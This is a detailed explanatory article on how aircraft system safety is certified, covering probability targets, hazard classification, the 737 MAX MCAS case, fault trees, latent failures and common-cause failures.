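The American rule for engine safety analysis, section 33.75, states its main targets as numbers. Hazardous engine effects, such as an uncontrolled fire or the release of high-energy debris, must be "extremely remote", which the rule defines as a range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per engine flight hour. This limit applies to their combined rate. But the FAA recognised that estimates for individual failures may be too imprecise to add up, so an applicant may instead show that no individual failure has a probability above 10⁻⁸ of causing a hazardous effect. When British officials derived the 10⁻⁹ figure, they had replaced a total with a limit on each item for a similar reason.

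Section 33.75 also lets applicants rely on engineering judgment, experience, and sound design and testing, because absolute proof is impossible at such low probabilities. For certain single parts whose failure rate nobody can sensibly estimate, it sets other requirements instead of a probability. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney asked for the same exception in the airliner rules. The FAA refused because the engine rule covers hazards to the engine, not their effects on a particular airplane.

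For small airplanes, the targets depend on the class of aircraft. In AC 23.1309-1E, a circular from 2011, the FAA allowed a catastrophic failure condition a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour in the lightest class, typically airplanes of up to 6,000 pounds with one piston engine. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for other airplanes up to that weight, 10⁻⁸ for heavier ones and 10⁻⁹ for commuter airplanes. For the lightest class, the agency used the same reasoning as the British but started with different inputs. It took a rate of one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, attributed a tenth of those accidents to systems, and assumed ten catastrophic conditions instead of a hundred:

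10⁻⁴ × 1/10 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

The rules therefore allow a catastrophic failure condition to be a thousand times as probable in the lightest airplanes as in an airliner. The same method can be used to derive the limit for different kinds of aircraft, but the number changes because it depends on the existing accident rate and on how many ways the designers think a system can cause a catastrophe.

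Responsibility for the small-airplane figures has since moved partly from the regulator to a standards organisation, ASTM International. In 2017 the FAA replaced many detailed requirements for these airplanes with broader ones and allowed applicants to comply through industry consensus standards that it accepts. The targets for each class now appear in one ASTM standard, F3230. A private committee can therefore publish the number as well as the method, but neither counts for certification until the FAA accepts it.

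For electric air taxis that take off vertically, EASA states the requirement in words in a special condition and gives the probabilities in its own guidance, the means of compliance. An aircraft that carries paying passengers or flies over cities must meet the same limit as an airliner for catastrophic conditions, 10⁻⁹. For other uses, the limit depends on the number of passengers: 10⁻⁹ for seven to nine, 10⁻⁸ for two to six, and 10⁻⁷ for one or none.

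| Aircraft or part | Where the number appears | Strictest limits, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems, US and EU | Regulators' guidance | 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic condition |
| Engines, US | The rule itself | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for all hazardous engine effects together |
| Small airplanes, US | FAA guidance and an ASTM standard | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic condition, depending on class |
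| Air taxis, EU | Regulator's guidance | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic condition, depending on use and passengers |

For air taxis, the FAA's non-binding guidance supplies more than numerical targets. It contains much of what an airliner manufacturer would find in the rules. The FAA had no complete set of airworthiness rules for powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. In July 2025 it published criteria for certifying some of them in an appendix to an advisory circular. The agency calls these criteria an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, according to JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *FAA AC more specificity for eVTOL TC applicants*. FLYING's *FAA Releases Powered-Lift Certification Guidance* reports that Beta, a manufacturer, welcomed the circular because it removed the need for special rulemaking.

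### Who checks compliance

The law requires the applicant to show compliance and the authority to find that the design complies, but in the United States the person who makes that finding may work for the applicant. Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private persons, and the agency has long delegated it to individual engineers. Since 2005 it has also been able to delegate to whole organisations, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Selected employees of a manufacturer can review their colleagues' analyses and test reports and find, on the FAA's behalf, that a design complies. The FAA addresses its 2024 circular to these designees as well as to manufacturers and its own engineers.

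The case for delegation is that the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to examine every document, and that the people who know a design best often work for its manufacturer. But these reviewers' careers depend on a company that wants its certificate soon. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals manufacturers select for this work. It also barred the FAA from delegating the review of safety assessments for critical design features of airliners until the agency itself had checked the assessments' underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

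Article 15 of EU Regulation 2018/1139, in EASA's *SECTION I* (2018), requires a company that designs aircraft to show that it meets the rules for design organisations. The company's approval specifies its privileges. An approved company can, for example, classify a change to its design as minor and then approve the change itself. EASA still decides whether to issue the type certificate for a new airliner.

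## How the severity of a failure decides which target applies

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a failure condition only after it has been classified as catastrophic. The applicant classifies each condition in a functional hazard assessment (FHA), a systematic review of what the airplane and its systems have to do, how each function could fail, and how severe the effects would be. The authority then reviews the classification.

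The FAA advises applicants to prepare the FHA early in a project, before the detailed safety analysis, and to update it as the design develops. For the whole airplane, the FHA deals with functions and not parts, so engineers can begin before they have settled on a design. They know that the airplane must slow down on the runway even if they have not decided how many hydraulic lines will supply the brakes. The work goes roughly as follows:

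1. List the functions of the airplane, such as controlling pitch or stopping on the ground, and then the functions of each system.
2. Suppose that each function is lost, wholly or partly, and then that it misbehaves, for example by acting when it should not.
3. Trace the effects in each phase of flight on the airplane, the pilots, the other people on board and anyone nearby, such as ground crew.
4. Consider what could make the effects worse or milder. Bad weather, smoke or a long diversion can aggravate them. A second system that does the same job can soften them, and so can pilots who notice the problem and correct it.
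5. Assign a class, from no safety effect to catastrophic.

Engineers also have to compare functions with one another. The FAA warns that failure conditions which are minor or major on their own may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

### An example: wheel braking

The table applies these steps to the wheel brakes. The classes are illustrative, and an applicant would have to justify them for its own airplane.

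| Failure condition | Phase | Likely effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of braking, no warning | Landing | The airplane runs off the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |
| Total loss of braking, with a warning in flight | Landing | The crew diverts to a longer runway and alerts the emergency services | Hazardous |
| Total loss of braking, no warning | Taxiing | The airplane hits an obstacle at low speed | Major |
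| Brakes apply by themselves | Take-off, too late to stop | The airplane can neither lift off nor stop on the runway | Catastrophic |

The first two rows describe the same loss of braking, without and with a warning. The warning relaxes the limit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, so it has to be reliable too. If a failure is catastrophic when the crew does not know about it, the FAA expects the combination of that failure and a failed warning to be extremely improbable. It also expects applicants to classify the loss of the warning by itself as major unless they can show otherwise.

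The FAA exempts certain single brake failures from section 25.1309(b), and so from this procedure, because it considers their circumstances too varied for anyone to determine their outcome or frequency in a structured way. Under a separate rule, such a failure may at most double the distance the airplane needs to stop.

### What the class decides

The FAA describes classification as "necessarily qualitative", yet the permitted probability falls a hundredfold from major to hazardous, and again from hazardous to catastrophic. Suppose an engineer calculates that a condition will occur 3 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour. The design meets the limit if the condition is major, but the probability is 30 times too high if it is hazardous and 3,000 times too high if it is catastrophic.

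The class also determines requirements other than the probability target. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. The FAA generally expects a detailed safety analysis for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, but for a major one it may accept a comparison with a similar system that has a good service record. The FHA also determines how rigorously the company has to develop the function. If the class is wrong, an analyst can build a flawless fault tree and compare the result with the wrong limit, or never build one because the class did not require it.

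The authority's main protection is to review the classes before the applicant relies on them. The FAA has also published a policy statement on how to classify failures that make an airplane leave the runway, so applicants have less discretion over those.

### Credit for pilot action

An applicant can justify a lower severity class by showing that the pilots will deal with a failure before it becomes dangerous. Under the FAA's 2024 circular, the applicant should verify that the airplane gives the necessary indication, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, should review these points as appropriate. Complex cases may need a simulator or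 flight test.

The applicant should also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all, and describe the required action in the flight manual. The FAA does not accept crew action as a substitute for appropriate system design.

If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the applicant may treat the action as successfully done and does not have to include a probability that the pilots will fail, because the FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. The credit is therefore all or nothing, so the analysis can leave out a large risk. Suppose a malfunction would destroy the airplane if the pilots did nothing, but is only major if they respond correctly. As a major condition, it may occur up to 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If pilots respond wrongly once in a hundred times, the malfunction will cause crashes at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times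 the limit for a catastrophic condition. To stay within that limit, pilots could respond wrongly no more than once in 10,000 times.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on credit of this kind when it classified failures of a new function on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the reading from either angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, so one faulty sensor could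 activate it.

Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in the normal range of flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as its design allowed. It expected pilots to notice the movement from the turning trim wheel, the changed flight path or the heavier control column, and to trim the airplane back at once. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's flight-test guidance, which included the assumption that a pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve unusual control forces.

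The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which the FAA set up in 2019 with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how quickly Boeing expected pilots to act. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), FAA guidance for test pilots often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, a movement Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

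The JATR found no studies to support those times. It cited research in which pilots of small airplanes took many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a ten-second MCAS test scenario that one of Boeing's test pilots considered catastrophic.

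Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor. The pilots in the test therefore did not face the other effects of a false reading. These included a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It had designed the system for tight turns at high speed, but in March 2016 it decided to extend it to low speeds to improve the airplane's behaviour near a stall. Christopher Hart, who chaired the JATR, said the change turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had reassessed the hazards in a simulator and that the classification had not changed. But the JATR found no documented safety analysis of any software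 version after the last high-speed-only version. Boeing considered high speed the critical case. It also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would return the airplane to trim each time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The stick shaker activated, and after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, two and a half times the assumed response time. The pilots countered it, but it activated repeatedly, including more than 20 times in about six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died. Another crew had faced the same false reading on the airplane's previous flight. Their captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off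 for the rest of the flight and continued to the destination.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. Flight data suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim after MCAS activated a second time, but the airplane was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again and MCAS activated once more. All 157 people on board died. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights had responded differently, and that none had responded as Boeing assumed.

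### Faults in the method, its use and its oversight

The House committee's staff concluded that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" because the MAX had crashed twice even though Boeing and the FAA both suggested it had complied with the rules. That argument depends on the airplane having complied, and the JATR wrote that Boeing's documentation was so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to assess whether the company had fully demonstrated compliance. The failures the JATR described came partly from the assessment method and partly from how Boeing and the FAA used it.

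One weakness was the FAA's guidance, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly but didn't clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that safety assessments needed better methods for including human responses. Another weakness was that the rules for modified airplanes focused on what the manufacturer had changed and the areas affected by the change. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so they fell outside that review, even though MCAS had made a false reading far more dangerous.

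The JATR found that Boeing had also not followed its own instructions for safe design when it developed MCAS. These told engineers to consider eliminating a hazard, or adding design features or warnings, before relying on pilots. MCAS could not compare sensors, and its authority was not limited enough to keep the effects of a failure within the assigned class. Boeing's analysis of combined failures examined a single worst case for the sensors, in which one side failed and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it missed the effect that one false reading could now have.

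Boeing also used an unusual calculation for an MCAS failure that it had classed as hazardous. It multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1/1000 chance that the airplane would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly. The system could therefore have a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per hour and still meet the limit of 10⁻⁷. The JATR objected that the 1/1000 figure was meant for selecting flight tests, not for this calculation.

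The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the information was scattered across many documents and went to groups that did not work together. The JATR concluded that the agency's technical staff would not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. It submitted the FHA only when the FAA was about to authorise official test flights, too late for the agency to influence the design. Even then the FAA received only a summary, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. A description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' operating manual in early 2016, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand the system.

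The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing. The House investigators went further than the JATR in assigning blame. They cited a culture of concealment, pressure to compete with Airbus, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

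### The 2020 act and the new circular

In September 2019 the NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA. The most important for classification was that manufacturers should consider every alert and indication that could accompany a failure before they assume that pilots will respond correctly. The recommendation covered the MAX and all other airliners certified in the United States. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. Indonesian investigators repeated all seven in their October 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash and added 25 of their own, according to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

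Some changes applied to the MAX alone. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the airplane's return to service, lists reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor and repeated activation of MCAS as the first two safety issues. Boeing also had to explain how its whole-airplane FHA and its FHAs for individual systems worked together. The board that reviewed the redesign accepted the explanation, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

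The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 changed the wider process and restricted delegation. According to the FAA, section 115 of the Act required the agency to emphasise that applicants should clearly document certain technical details and failure modes, and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA did so in 2024, in revision 1B of its circular on section 25.1309.

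Under the revised circular, an applicant should record the basis for each classification, such as an analysis or a simulator test, support its assumptions, and identify any action the crew has to take. If it cannot validate an assumption that decides whether a failure condition is acceptable, it should make the analysis or the design more conservative, or show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption. A manufacturer in Boeing's position would therefore have to write down that a "major" classification depended on pilots reacting within four seconds, and give its evidence for that assumption.

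These duties appear in a voluntary circular, which recommends that applicants consider pilot response time but does not set a value for it. The FAA lists four older NTSB recommendations that its 2024 rule addresses, but not the set from 2019. In one of the four, A-14-119, the NTSB had already asked the FAA to make sure that applicants justify their assumptions when they use new technology. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) also reviewed the human factors recommendations that followed the crashes, and GAMA (2023) makes its own proposals on topics that include assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the FHA.

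### Whether the applicant can choose its own target

A manufacturer that controls the classification can in effect choose which target it has to meet. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers who have already designed a system have a reason to believe that pilots can cope with its failures. The JATR reported a perception that Boeing used FHA reports to document a finished design rather than to shape it. The reports that covered MCAS were updates of those for the previous 737, and the JATR saw little sign that Boeing had used them to look for new hazards.

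Satcom Guru's 2019 blog post *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* argues that a "hazardous" rating would have forced Boeing to give MCAS two channels. This slightly overstates the rule, which bans single failures only for catastrophic conditions. But a hazardous rating would still have required Boeing to show that a false reading would trigger MCAS no more than about once in ten million flight hours, which is hard to do with one sensor on the outside of an airplane.

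Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the applicant only proposes a class, and that the authority can reject it or withhold the certificate. The JATR's findings partly support them. Its members believed that MCAS would probably have been designed more safely if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. If the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have opened a formal inquiry into this new use of the stabiliser. The inquiry would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

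But this safeguard depends on the authority having enough information, time and staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while the Boeing organisation that certified designs on the agency's behalf had about 1,500. Better staffing might not have been enough, because the assumption of a four-second response came from the FAA's own guidance. A reviewer who checked Boeing's work against that guidance could have approved it.

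JATR members therefore recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard for which crew action is a key protection, and ask whether it could be catastrophic. The 2024 circular leaves the first part of that work to applicants, who are to consider what happens if the crew does not act. If the result is severe, the FAA's guidance points them towards better warnings, but not necessarily towards a stricter class.

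## How the probability of a failure condition is calculated

A manufacturer must show that a failure condition it has classed as catastrophic will practically never happen. It cannot test an airplane for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the condition's probability from the failure rates of the parts that could combine to cause it. Parts such as pumps, valves and sensors fail often enough for those rates to be measured. ARP4761A describes the usual procedure, which SAE International intends mainly for new designs and for existing designs affected by a change. A manufacturer that reuses an old design in a new model can also draw on service experience.

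### From proposed design to finished airplane

The FAA draws the process as a V. On the left side, engineers evaluate preliminary designs, starting from the functional hazard assessment, and on the right side, they evaluate final designs.

Early in the design process, engineers use a preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA) to check whether a proposed design could meet the limit and work out what each part would have to achieve. Suppose that an airliner must not lose all its wheel braking without warning more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and that the designers propose two separate brake systems. If each fails with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on a one-hour flight, both fail on the same flight with a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just within the limit. The 3 × 10⁻⁵ figure and the assumption that no single cause can disable both systems then become requirements for whoever designs each system. If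 no supplier can build a brake system that reliable, the manufacturer can still add a third at this stage.

Manufacturers make a similar preliminary assessment of the whole aircraft, often before they have all the data. EUROCAE's *Guidance on conducting an AFHA and PASA for a VTOL* (2026), which uses a vertical-takeoff aircraft as its example, recommends starting with easily available information. Engineers then repeat the analysis once they have results for the individual systems, and check their early assumptions.

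The information about individual parts comes from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects up to the system and then the airplane. A valve may stick open, stick shut or leak, for example, and perhaps only one of these matters for braking. The engineers also note which failures nobody would notice. The FAA considers it impractical to examine every part inside modern microchip-based units, so engineers often analyse such a unit's functions instead of its parts. This is less precise, but they can compensate by assuming that every failure of the unit has the effect they are worried about.

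An FMEA usually covers only the dominant ways of failing. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch faults in a signal. An analyst who examines one component at a time could easily miss it. A fault tree works in the other direction, from the failure condition down to its causes, and can help engineers find where such an obscure failure might bypass an otherwise fail-safe design.

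When the design is final, engineers check it in a system safety assessment (SSA), usually one for each system. They then examine the SSAs together in an aircraft safety assessment, because systems that pass separately may still fail in combination. The applicant should record the failure rates it used and their sources, its precautions against failures with a common cause, and any maintenance the result depends on.

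### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The failure condition is at the top of a fault tree. Below it, the analyst connects causes through gates. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen. An OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose that the two brake systems have separate pumps but draw their fluid through one shared valve. The airplane loses its braking if pump 1 or the valve fails, and pump 2 or the valve fails. Let each of the three parts have a probability of 10⁻⁵ of failing on a flight. An analyst who worked up the tree gate by gate would give each system a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and multiply the two, for a total of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. That answer is badly wrong, because the same valve appears in both branches. The logic simplifies to:

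(pump 1 OR valve) AND (pump 2 OR valve) = valve OR (pump 1 AND pump 2)

The right-hand side lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the failure condition. The two here are the valve alone and both pumps together. The true probability is therefore about 10⁻⁵, which is 25,000 times the first answer. The list also shows that the valve is a single failure with catastrophic effect, which the rule bans. Analysts therefore find the minimal cut sets before they put in any numbers.

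### From failure rates to a probability per flight hour

The calculation itself takes four steps:

1. Probability of an event ≈ failure rate × exposure time
2. Probability of a cut set = product of the probabilities of its events
3. Probability of the failure condition per flight ≈ sum over all the cut sets
4. Average probability per flight hour = average probability per flight ÷ average flight time in hours

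Exposure time is the period between one moment when a part is known to be working and the next. For an active failure, which someone notices during the flight when it happens, exposure time is normally the length of the flight. For a latent failure, it is the time between checks, which can be hundreds of flights.

The formula in step 1 is an approximation. For a constant failure rate λ and an exposure time t, the exact probability is 1 − e^(−λt). EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* uses the simple product λt for latent failures as long as the result is no more than 0.1, at which point it is about 5 percent too high. The sum in step 3 also overestimates the probability, which is the safer error, because it double-counts occasions when two cut sets happen together. The exact formula has 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n cut sets. *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, from the mathematics website MathPages, notes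 that thirty cut sets would need more than a billion terms.

Dividing by the flight time in Step 4 makes airplanes with different flight lengths comparable. MathPages explains that because airliners cruise at roughly the same speed, the result is roughly proportional to deaths per passenger mile. The same limit can then apply to airplanes that make one-hour flights and to those that make ten-hour flights.

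The FAA makes an exception for failure conditions that matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing. In its 2024 circular, it tells applicants to calculate the probability per flight and divide by one hour, whatever the real flight time. Suppose a catastrophic landing failure has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight on an airplane whose average flight lasts ten hours. Dividing by ten hours, as usual, gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the limit, but dividing by one hour gives 5 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds it.

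MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk*, whose author helped write ARP4761A, objects that the timing of a failure within a flight makes no difference to deaths per passenger mile, and that the exception puts the FAA at odds with EASA. The FAA makes the exception so that a long cruise does not average out the risk of a short phase. The usual division allows a long-haul airplane more risk per landing because it lands less often, while the FAA's exception gives passengers the same protection at every landing.

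### When a fault tree is not enough

A latent, or hidden, failure is less likely to be present just after an inspection than just before the next one, so over many flights its average probability is about half its value at the end of the inspection interval. If a condition needs two latent failures with the same inspection interval, the average probability of having both is a third of the product of their end-of-interval probabilities, according to MathPages. This is higher than the quarter given by multiplying the two averages, because both probabilities are high at the same time.

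The FAA's 2024 circular is confusing here. In the text, the FAA tells applicants to add up the probabilities for all the flights in the period and divide by the number of flights. But the printed formula for a latent failure divides the probability at the end of one flight by the number of flights. For a part that fails 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour and is inspected every 400 flights of 2.5 hours, the method in the text gives an average of about 2 × 10⁻³. Read literally, the formula gives 10⁻⁵ at the end of the interval, which is 200 times lower. MathPages calls the rewritten appendix incoherent and favors the version in the FAA's 2002 draft, which EASA also uses.

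Repairs can affect the result even more than averaging. Suppose that two parts each fail once in a million hours, that a failure of either one can go unnoticed for 1,000 nine-hour flights, and that both must fail to cause the condition. If the double failure would also go unnoticed, the formula from MathPages gives an average of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. If the crew would notice the double failure and have it repaired before the next flight, the average is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The cut set is the same in both cases, so a simple fault tree does not distinguish them.

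Engineers can represent the difference in a Markov model. They define the states a system can be in, such as both parts working, one failed, or both failed, and the rates at which failures and repairs move it between them. Solving the model's equations gives the probability of each state over time. The FAA recommends the method where fault trees are hard to use, but warns that it often becomes more complicated. A system of twenty parts, each either working or failed, has over a million possible states.

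For large systems, engineers may use model-based safety analysis instead. They build a computer model of how each component can fail and how its failure affects other components, then use software to search the model for combinations of failures that lead to the failure condition. The analysis is then easier to update after a design change, but it will miss any failure or effect that the engineers left out of the model.

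### A worked example with seven cut sets

The FAA works through an example of a catastrophic failure condition in an appendix to its circular. The airplane in the example has an average flight of 2.5 hours. Five active failures (A1 to A5) and five latent ones (L1 to L5) can contribute to the condition. In a table, the FAA multiplies each failure's rate by its exposure time.

| Event | Failure rate per hour | Exposure time | Probability |
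|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A3 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 hours | 1.625 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A4 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| L1 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 hours | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| L2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| L3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| L4 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| L5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

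The fault tree has seven minimal cut sets. Multiplying the probabilities within each set and dividing by 2.5 gives the results below. The last column concerns the separate limits on latent failures.

| Cut set | Events | Probability per flight | Probability per flight hour | Limits on latent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, L1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails |
| 2 | A2, L3 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails |
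| 3 | A4, L3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails |
| 4 | A4, L5 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes |
| 5 | A2, A5 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | Do not apply: no latent failure |
| 6 | A3, L4 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ | Passes |
| 7 | A2, L1, L2 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | Do not apply: three failures |
| Total | | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | |

The total of 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour is within the limit of 10⁻⁹. Almost half comes from the first cut set, even though A1 is the rarest active failure, because L1 can stay hidden for 1,000 hours. The total is somewhat pessimistic because every latent failure is counted at the probability it reaches just before an inspection. Averaged over all flights, the total would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

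Some of these figures differ from the ones the FAA printed because its table contains errors. The table gives the failure rates of L3 in cut set 2 and L5 in cut set 4 as 10⁶, or a million failures per hour, instead of 10⁻⁶. For cut set 3, it adds the per-flight probabilities of A2 and A4 to get 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ but labels the sum as per flight hour. The correct hourly figure is 3 × 10⁻⁵. It also labels A3's per-flight probability of 1.625 × 10⁻⁶ as per flight hour, when the hourly figure is 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

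EASA uses the same example with the right exponents and units, but it gives cut set 5 as 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The correct figure is 5.0 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ divided by 2.5. None of these errors changes whether the design passes, but confusing the units could matter in a closer case. For example, A4 by itself just meets an hourly limit of 10⁻⁵, but an analyst who used the per-flight figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ would wrongly conclude that it exceeds the limit.

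### Why a design under 10⁻⁹ can still fail

An average over the whole fleet does not show how much danger a particular airplane is in. Once L1 has failed in the example, the airplane is one failure away from catastrophe, and it may fly in that state for hundreds of hours. MathPages illustrates the importance of time with a latent condition that arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If each occurrence lasts ten flights, one more failure would be catastrophic on 70 flights. If the failure rate is the same but mechanics inspect only every 10,000 flights, that number rises to 70,000.

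Paragraph (b)(5) of section 25.1309 therefore limits catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, if either can stay latent for more than one flight. The applicant first has to show that it is impractical to make the design more fault-tolerant, for example by adding a monitor that would reveal the hidden failure. It then has to meet two numerical limits:

- **The latent failure must be unlikely to be present.** This is the 1/1000 limit on the combined probability of the latent failures that could join each active failure. EASA specifies that applicants should use the worst flight, the last one before an inspection.
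- **The remaining risk must be low.** If a latent failure has already happened, the active failures that would then cause the catastrophe must have a combined probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.

In the example, A1 can combine with L1, whose probability of 4 × 10⁻³ is four times the latent limit of 1/1000. The manufacturer could bring it down to the limit by inspecting every 250 hours instead of every 1,000.

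L3 is a harder problem. Once L3 has failed, either A2 or A4 would cause the catastrophe, and together they have a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is three times the limit on remaining risk, which is more than even the factor of two that the FAA allows for remote conditions. Inspecting every five hours instead of every ten wouldn't help, because the limit assumes that L3 has already failed. The manufacturer would need more reliable parts, another layer of protection, or an automatic test before every flight. With the test, L3 could not stay hidden for more than one flight, so these limits would no longer apply.

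A design can meet both limits and still exceed the allowed probability for a catastrophic condition. A latent probability of 1/1000 and a remaining risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour multiply to 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁹. The FAA points out that a design with a latent probability of 1/1000 needs a remaining risk of about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and one with a remaining risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour needs a latent probability of 10⁻⁴.

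The FAA added these limits in 2024 because weak design standards for latent failures had contributed to accidents and incidents. Its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying an airplane on which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. EASA had adopted similar limits in January 2020. Its proposal drew on the report of the American working group on latent failures, including the dissenting opinions. According to MathPages, the fuel tank rule, section 25.981, has since 2001 limited latent failures that could ignite fuel far more strictly than the new rule limits those in other systems.

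The 2024 rule also makes some of the calculation's assumptions binding on airlines. If the result depends on an inspection every 250 hours, the manufacturer may have to list that inspection as a certification maintenance requirement, a compulsory task in the airplane's maintenance instructions. Manufacturers had long set such tasks, but the FAA's rules had not required them to. The FAA still prefers monitors, which alert the crew when a failure happens, to inspections.

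### How a shared cause defeats the multiplication

Multiplying the probabilities in a cut set is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose two channels of a flight-control computer each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵ on a one-hour flight, and losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. The next table adds a small share of failures from causes, such as overheating, that disable both channels at once.

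| Share of each channel's failures that disable both | Both fail independently | Shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
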